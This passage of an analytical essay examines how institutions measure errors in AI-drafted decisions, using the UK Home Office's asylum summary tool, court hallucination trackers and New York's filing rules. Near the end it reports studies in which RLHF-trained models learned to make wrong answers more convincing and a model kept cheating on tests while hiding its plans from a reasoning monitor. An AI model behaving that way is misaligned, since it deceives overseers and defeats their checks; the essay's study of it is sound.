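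Seeding also measures only the office's reviewers, because the office can't send claimants letters with deliberate mistakes in them. To find out how many errors claimants catch, it could review a random sample of letters after the time limit for appeals, record the errors, and check which ones the recipients had complained about, much as Localio and colleagues did with patients. It would then have to correct the errors it found, even though the time limit had passed.

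### What a count is still good for

Counting caught errors takes an office little extra work, because it has to answer complaints anyway, and the count gives a minimum for the number of errors made. If an office has accepted 220 complaints and was right to do so, it made at least 220 errors. Sometimes the minimum is enough, as when a parole board has relied on even one non-existent case. That problem is worth investigating whatever the board's overall error rate.

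Counts can also show a trend if detection rates stay the same. In the invented office, hidden errors rose by 50 percent, from 1,000 to 1,500, and the number that claimants caught also rose by 50 percent, from 20 to 30. The total did not show this increase because source-checkable errors fell by much more, so an office should at least publish a separate count for each kind of error. Small counts are unreliable, though. If nothing had changed, chance alone would split the 50 caught errors at least this unevenly between the two periods about one time in five.

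Detection rates can change over time. KFF reports that people appealed 7.5 percent of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2019 and 11.5 percent in 2024, and that insurers reversed more than 80 percent of appealed refusals every year. Reversals therefore rose by roughly half as a share of all refusals. The increase in appeals alone could have caused this, even if the quality of the refusals did not change.

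Hospitals have seen a larger change. According to HHS OIG, hospitals' own systems missed 86 percent of the patient harm that its reviewers identified for a 2012 report, but only 49 percent for a 2025 report. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* explains that investigators could not tell whether hospitals had recorded a further 16 percent of the events in the newer report. The share of harm that hospitals recorded therefore rose from 14 percent to between 35 and 51 percent. A hospital that harmed the same number of patients in both periods could have recorded at least two and a half times as many events in the second. Anyone judging the hospital by that count would have thought it was becoming more dangerous, when its staff were only getting better at noticing or recording harm.

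The count also depends on how errors are defined. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals often missed events because they defined harm narrowly. A benefits office could likewise reduce its count by recording a successful complaint about an omission as "new information from the claimant".

### Does a false citation show that nobody read the draft?

The best argument for paying attention to caught errors is that some may be evidence of errors nobody has caught. If a signed letter cites a non-existent ruling, the official evidently did not look it up, and may not have read the draft at all. An official who skipped the easiest check has probably skipped harder ones, such as comparing the summary with the medical file. On this view, a single false citation is a reason to distrust the whole letter, and possibly the official's other letters.

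A false citation in a letter is stronger evidence that nobody read the draft if careful readers usually remove such citations. Suppose that officials sign 1,000 of an office's 10,000 drafts without reading them, and that the model puts a false citation in 5 percent of all drafts. The unread drafts then contain 50 false citations and the others contain 450. If officials remove 90 percent of the false citations in the drafts they read, 45 remain there, and all 50 remain in the unread drafts. More than half of the letters with a false citation (50 of 95) were therefore signed unread, compared with 10 percent of all letters. If officials remove only 40 percent, 270 remain in the drafts they read, and only 16 percent of the letters with a false citation were signed unread. A false citation would then be weak evidence that nobody read the draft, because many conscientious officials would be reading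 for substance and assuming that the citations are right.

Some of the decisions with false sources support the argument. Judges Neals and Wingate both said their error-filled drafts had gone out before the usual review. The Canadian refugee decision is evidence against it, if the man's lawyer is right that the board member misunderstood the case law. But these decisions attracted attention because of their false statements, so they can't show whether decisions without false statements received more care.

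A citation checker would also destroy the signal, because once it removes false citations from every draft, a letter the official never read looks the same as one they studied for an hour. False citations are still worth removing because they do harm themselves. An office could keep some of the signal by recording what the checker finds and correcting the draft only after the official has signed it off.

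If false citations are a sign of unread drafts, letters that contain them should also contain more hidden errors. A department, or an auditor with access to its files, could test this by collecting letters that went out with a false citation and matching each one with a letter about a similar claim, from the same period and the same model, that had none. Someone would first correct the false citations so that reviewers did not know which letters had contained them. The reviewers would then read both files in full and look for omissions, evidence given the wrong weight and legal errors. With 200 letters in each group, and hidden errors in 20 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other, the comparison would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

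Even a clear difference could have another cause. A model may invent rulings more often in difficult cases, which also produce more omissions, however carefully the official reads the draft. The department's computer logs would help by showing how long the official had the draft open, whether they opened the medical file, and what they changed.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would plant one false citation and one omission in each of several drafts and assign the drafts to officials at random. If officials who miss the false citations also miss more of the omissions, a false citation in a signed letter is evidence that the official who signed it is more likely to miss omissions. If missing one kind of error is unrelated to missing the other, the false citation shows only that nobody looked it up.

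## Whether institutions mistake caught errors for quality

A count of caught errors can mislead an institution only if the institution relies on it. The argument that institutions do rely on it has three premises:

1. Institutions mostly learn about errors in AI-drafted decisions when someone catches them.
2. People catch some kinds of error much more often than others.
3. Institutions treat the number of caught errors as a measure of how good their decisions are.

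If all three are true, an institution will overrate decisions whose errors are hard to see and mistake the removal of visible errors for a general improvement.

Affected people clearly detect some errors far more often than others, because they can look up a ruling but not a fact they don't know is missing. The difference is less certain for trained reviewers, since physicians checking AI-drafted messages missed omissions about as often as other errors. The best public evidence on what institutions see, and how they interpret it, comes from the UK Home Office, the interior ministry, which decides asylum claims.

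### A tool that summarises asylum interviews

The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the caseworkers who decide the claims. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises official information about the countries people have fled. Both run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*.

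The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of the summary tool in two offices between May and October 2024. Caseworkers with summaries logged 334 cases, and a comparison group without them logged 95. Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way.

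Caseworkers with a summary got through the transcript 23 minutes faster on average than those without one. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from each group, found that similar shares met the standard, and concluded that the tool had not affected decision quality.

Only 26 caseworkers answered the evaluation's survey, and their views were mixed. Of these, 77 percent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 percent thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23 percent were not fully confident in it. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) cites a report by the news outlet Context that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information. The published evaluation leaves out this figure. Caseworkers received only summaries that had passed the specialists' check, so if the report is right, the specialists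 missed some errors.

### The checks after the rollout

The summary tool went into general use on 27 April 2026. Specialists now check a sample of summaries rather than reading every one first, and the results became public only through freedom of information requests and questions in Parliament. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that specialists had checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 (22 percent) failed.

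The remaining 19 summaries neither passed nor failed. The specialists may have flagged these as doubtful, since flagged and failed summaries both go to a second review. Specialists gave 56 summaries a second review, and 30 of them, or 15 percent of the original 203, failed it.

Open Rights Group treats both 22 and 15 percent as significantly worse than the pilot's 9 percent, but this comparison is less reliable than it appears because the pilot and the later checks used different tests. The group also concedes that the exact procedure for failing a summary is unclear, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

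| | Pilot, 2024 | General use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All of them | 203 |
| When missing information counted | It could get a summary removed | Specialists score it, but it cannot fail a summary by itself |
| Result | 9 percent removed | 22 percent failed the first review; 15 percent failed the second |

In September 2026 the Home Office said that a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency with the transcript. The marking form's five criteria also include relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. A summary can therefore get the lowest possible score for relevance and still pass.

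In a hypothetical case, a woman tells her interviewer that police arrested her twice and that her brother disappeared after the second arrest. The summary accurately describes her family, her journey and the first arrest, but omits the second arrest and her brother's disappearance. A specialist might find the summary useful for getting to know the case and approve it, even though the omitted events could be her strongest reason for fearing return.

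A specialist who noticed an omission might also mark the summary as not useful, so omissions may explain some of the 45 failures. The pass and fail totals don't separate these from other failures. But the Home Office has relevance scores for the summaries it sampled, and it could publish those scores with almost no effort.

#### How many summaries nobody checked

The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool has produced. Illingworth estimates about 70,000 in four months, by multiplying the 17,515 cases the Home Office handles in an average month by four. On that estimate, specialists checked about 0.3 percent of the summaries.

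The actual number of summaries is probably lower. The tool started at the end of April, so the period covers only about three months of general use, and some of the cases may not have involved a new summary. Three months at the same rate would mean about 53,000 summaries, with 0.4 percent of them checked.

The precision of a random sample depends mostly on its size, so the small share of summaries checked is not the sample's main weakness, although it has attracted a lot of criticism. If specialists picked the 203 summaries at random, the 22 percent failure rate is accurate to within about 6 percentage points, whether the tool produced 20,000 summaries or 200,000. The small share matters because checking 203 summaries protects at most 203 claimants. In the pilot, specialists kept the bad summaries they found away from caseworkers. Now nearly all bad summaries reach a caseworker unchecked.

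#### Seven reports

Caseworkers who notice a bad summary can write to a dedicated inbox. It received seven reports in four months.

Suppose, cautiously, that the tool produced only 10,000 summaries in that time and that 15 percent of them would have failed both reviews. That makes 1,500 bad summaries and seven reports, or fewer than one for every 200. A manager who saw only the inbox would have thought the tool was nearly faultless. Illingworth likewise argues that the seven reports are evidence about the inbox and not about the summaries.

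Caseworkers have little reason to write in to report a mistake, because someone who spots one while reading the transcript can ignore the summary and carry on. In the pilot, mistakes were also harder to spot than they needed to be, because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left these references out to keep the tool simple.

Claimants can't add to the seven. Anna Turley, the minister responsible since July, confirmed in August that the Home Office does not specifically tell them when it has used AI on their claims. According to Illingworth, claimants may correct their interview record but may not see its summary. They can detect an error in the summary only if it reappears in the refusal letter. Fabricated sources are more likely to surface that way. In July a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document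 in a refusal, although it is not clear whether either of the two tools was involved.

### The Home Office's defence

Alex Norris, the previous minister, answered two written questions from MPs in April 2026, one a week before the rollout and the other the day after it. The first, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), was about error rates, and Norris gave the pilot's figures of 9 and 23 percent. The second, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), was about how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied that a person decides every claim, that caseworkers must read all the evidence first, and that routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document. Norris also mentioned an inbox for reporting errors.

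None of these measures stops a bad summary from reaching a caseworker, which is what the MP had asked about. But they may stop it from doing harm, and critics of the tool need to take that seriously. A failed summary doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong decision, because the caseworker might notice the mistake in the transcript, or the claim might succeed or fail on other evidence. Nobody has published a comparison of the failed summaries with the decisions that followed, so we can't work out from the 22 percent how many people were wrongly refused. The 68 percent that passed outright isn't much reassurance either, because a summary that omits the second arrest could pass and still contribute to a wrong refusal.

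Illingworth doubts that caseworkers still read everything, because the 23 minutes saved are minutes of reading the transcript, and the tool can save them only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This goes a little too far. The saving in the evaluation was 32 percent, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 minutes with one. That is still enough time to read 50 pages at about a minute each, and a caseworker who already knows the outline of a story can read faster. Some of the saving may also come from caseworkers who use the summary as a reminder when they return to a case after a break. Still, caseworkers with a summary spent less time with the transcript, and they could have used the time saved to reread difficult passages.

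The pilot's finding of no effect on decisions is weak support for the current system. Specialists had already removed the worst 9 percent of summaries, so the pilot tested the effect of summaries that someone had checked. It was also too small. Even if reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases instead of a sample, and about half of the decisions had met the standard, a difference would have had to be at least 16 percentage points for the pilot to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Only 11 caseworkers gave interviews. None of them thought the summary had influenced their decisions, but people aren't good at noticing the effect of information they never saw.

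Most of this appears in the evaluation, which described its findings as small-scale and recommended continuous monitoring in the early stages and a full evaluation after deployment. The Home Office has since committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article. The same article quotes OpenAI as saying it plans to retire GPT-4 in January. If that includes the version the summary tool uses, the Home Office will have to switch models and repeat its checks. A newer model would probably make fewer factual errors, but it might omit just as many facts.

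The Home Office paid specialists to check a sample of the summaries, and the sample gave a much worse picture than the seven reports it had received. It therefore avoided the crude mistake in the argument's third premise, which would have been to conclude from those reports that the summaries were good. Its mistake is in how it defines failure, since a false statement disqualifies a summary but an omission need not.

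The policy search tool fits the argument better. In April, Norris said that specialists were still testing it. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that the testing had stopped by August, and the tool has no equivalent of the 203 checks. The Home Office now relies much more on caseworkers to notice when the tool gives a wrong or incomplete account of a country.

### Counting hallucinations in court

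Courts have no equivalent of the Home Office's sample, but there are lists of AI hallucination cases. The best known is the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's AI Hallucination Cases database, which covers many countries and held more than 2,293 incidents when Williams cited it in July 2026. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate tracker for the UK, which reached 100 entries in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

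Most of these incidents are errors in documents that lawyers and other parties submitted to a court, not in decisions. Such errors are easier to catch because an opponent reads each filing closely and a judge may check it too.

Charlotin sorts the errors into fabricated authorities, false quotations, misrepresented authorities and outdated advice. All of these are errors in the text that a reader can discover by looking up the source or the current law. The list has no category for a ruling that a lawyer should have cited and didn't. A lawyer whose chatbot missed the controlling case will usually lose the argument, and the judgment will not mention AI. Charlotin warns that the database covers only incidents that courts have dealt with, which must be a fraction of the total.

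In Lee's breakdown, employment tribunals account for 24 percent of the entries, the First-tier Tribunal for 21 percent, the High Court for 17 percent and the Upper Tribunal for 16 percent. About 64 percent of entries involve people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves. Another 18 percent involve lawyers acting for clients, and the rest are mixed or unclear.

Lee warns against concluding from the figures that people without lawyers are the most careless users of AI, because the figures describe a collection and do not give error rates for different groups. Employment tribunals hear many people who represent themselves, and a made-up case may attract more suspicion in a clumsy submission than in a polished brief. Some entries are also only suspected or disputed uses of AI, and one judgment can produce more than one entry.

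The growth of the tracker is hard to interpret for similar reasons. In February 2025 Lee knew of two or three British incidents and expected better technology to make the problem insignificant by now, but the count has reached 100. The list could keep growing even if models invented fewer cases per document every month, because far more people use them, judges and opponents have learned to check, and a barrister known for collecting these incidents will hear about more of them.

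The two compilers of the lists do not mistake them for a measure of quality, and both attach warnings. But the lists still influence what other people worry about, including those who write court rules.

### What New York's rules target

In March 2026 the New York court system adopted a policy on AI in court filings, with a model rule that individual judges can choose to apply. Williams explains that the rule requires lawyers, and people without lawyers, to "carefully review" any filing that AI helped write and "independently ensure" that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". By signing, they certify that they did the review, and a judge can sanction them if they did not.

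This duty specifically addresses fabrication, the error the databases mainly record. All other errors fall under a general requirement of careful review, and the rule does not specify how much review is enough. A lawyer who looked up every citation but missed a controlling ruling could sign in good faith.

Limiting the rule to fabricated cases is reasonable because they are easy to define and prove, and no filing should contain one. A rule against leaving out anything important would lead to repeated disputes over what is important. American lawyers must already disclose controlling authority that goes against their client, but only if they know about it, so this duty doesn't help when the tool missed a ruling and the lawyer never heard of it.

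The policy for New York's own judges and staff has a similar emphasis. It describes general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research because they may produce "incorrect or fabricated citations and analysis". A technology division decides which tools staff may use, but its approval means only that a tool is technologically safe, not that it can summarise a file without leaving out something important.

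Williams argues that when institutions lack measurements of how these tools fail, they fall back on procedures such as training, checklists and mandatory review. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case from Mississippi, a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the lawyer's firm had a written policy requiring independent verification. The judge ordered the lawyer to take training courses on AI.

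The clearest example of the mistake in the third premise comes from advice to legal aid organisations. A playbook from the state bar association suggests that they track the percentage of AI outputs that staff accept on first review. As Williams points out, a high percentage may mean that the tool is reliable or that the reviewer is lenient. The playbook also tells organisations to measure error rates, but that requires someone to establish the right answer. Acceptance takes little effort to record, so a small charity will probably end up with only the acceptance rate.

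### Fixing only what people notice

When an office corrects only the letters that people complain about, the other faulty letters stay wrong. That is unfair to the people who received them, but it doesn't make later letters worse. The danger is greater if the office also adjusts its AI system to reduce complaints, because complaints fall whether the system makes fewer errors or makes errors that fewer people notice.

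The Home Office's marking rule allows this. Suppose that each fact in a summary has a 1 percent chance of contradicting the transcript and, to simplify, that one contradiction fails the summary. A summary with 30 facts will fail 26 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰), and one with 15 facts will fail 14 percent of the time. An official who prompted the model to write shorter summaries could almost halve the failure rate without making the model any more accurate. The relevance scores would reflect the lost information, but they don't affect the result. Summaries must also be useful, which limits how short they can get, but a summary can lose many facts and still be useful for getting to know a case.

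Nobody has shown that the Home Office has done this, but researchers have seen something similar happen unintentionally when training language models.

One common training method has people rate a model's answers, then makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more likely. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested whether this makes answers better or only more convincing. People had between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer to a programming problem or a question about a long passage was correct. After the training, people approved of more answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems.

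The models had changed in ways that made their errors harder for a hurried checker to catch. They backed up wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and their programs contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for. Some wrong programs passed the simple tests people wrote for them.

Those were small models by today's standards, and people with more time would have caught more of the errors. Developers now also train models with automatic checks, such as running a program to see if it works. An answer that only seems right is less likely to pass these checks, but they have the same weakness if they cover only one part of what a model does. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model read the written reasoning of another that was learning to program. The model in training sometimes planned to cheat on the tests, and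 the researchers penalised it when its reasoning revealed this. Under strong enough pressure, it kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans.

The comparison with training is loose, because an office uses a model that is already finished. But the office also chooses between models, rewrites the instructions it gives them and decides whether to renew contracts, and each choice favours whatever has been well received so far. If all the feedback comes from complaints and accepted drafts, these choices could gradually favour text that nobody objects to. Illingworth mentions testing four chatbots on health questions and finding that the errors had gone but the omissions remained. This was only one informal test, but the result is to be expected if developers have mostly fixed what users notice.

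A department can protect itself by keeping one measure out of the tuning process. Reviewers would read a random sample of files in full, score omissions as strictly as false statements, and keep the sampled cases away from whoever adjusts the model's instructions. If complaints fell but the sample scores did not improve, that would be a warning.

### Institutions that look without waiting

Some institutions inspect decisions that nobody has challenged, so the claim that institutions mostly see caught errors is too strong as a general rule. Under a federal programme called Benefit Accuracy Measurement, American states regularly reinvestigate random samples of unemployment benefit claims, both paid and refused. The inspector general's review of 250 refusals by health insurers was a similar but smaller check.

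The Home Office's checks on its summaries are another example, and they count against Williams's doubts about measuring error rates in one-off documents. Although each of the 203 summaries was different, specialists could estimate how often the tool failed their test.

The Home Office also samples its asylum decisions. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), an independent inspector's report on how well this works, covers the second half of 2025, before the summary tool went into general use. The Home Office aimed to check 2 percent of decisions, down from 3.5 percent, and to score each from 1 to 5, with 1 and 2 counting as satisfactory. Inspectors calculated that 54 percent of the sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025. The Home Office's own figure was 62 percent, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two. Both were well below the target of 75 percent.

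People don't appeal against being granted asylum, so an office that waits for complaints will not learn of errors in those decisions. In August and September 2025, a central team examined a sample of 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 did not contain enough evidence to support a decision. This was one limited exercise, and some of those applicants may well have qualified.

The Home Office had difficulty learning from the errors that claimants caught. After it changed computer systems, it could not send data on appeal outcomes back to the offices that had made the decisions. Some offices found local workarounds, but caseworkers had no regular way of learning that a tribunal had overturned their refusals. For these offices, the argument's first premise was nearly the reverse of the truth, because they could see errors found by sampling more easily than errors claimants had proved.

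Checking decisions also has an advantage over checking an official tool's output, because staff may be using other tools. Tuckett's inspectors found that people had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in asylum decision letters and interviews. In a survey of 252 caseworkers, 15 percent said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones. A reviewer who compares a decision with its full file could find errors that unofficial tools introduced, which a review of official summaries would miss.

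The inspection suggests that better measurement does not automatically lead to better decisions. No main asylum office had met its quality targets for over two years. Managers had the scores, but in July 2025 they raised the productivity targets anyway. Of the caseworkers surveyed, 84 percent thought senior managers put quantity first, and 2 percent thought they put quality first. Managers were under heavy pressure to reduce a backlog of claims and the cost of housing people in hotels. They knew that quality was poor and had not mistaken a lack of complaints for quality, but they had other priorities.

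Sampling also depends on the people who do it. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the work of the specialists who score the decisions. Several offices were not doing these checks, and where they were done, only 38 percent of the assessments of decisions were satisfactory. In 2025, an internal team nevertheless raised its rating of the offices' own quality controls from "limited" to "moderate" without considering the quality scores.

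Institutions can also change how they label errors. The Home Office told inspectors about a plan, which ministers were then considering, to report its quality data differently. Decisions that score 3 or 4 now count as unsatisfactory. They contain at least one significant or critical error, although reviewers think the outcome was probably right. The plan would relabel them "correct decisions with errors". In the year to October 2025, inspectors counted 54 percent of sampled decisions as satisfactory, and another 40 percent scored 3 or 4. Under the plan, the Home Office could have described 94 percent of the sample as correct.
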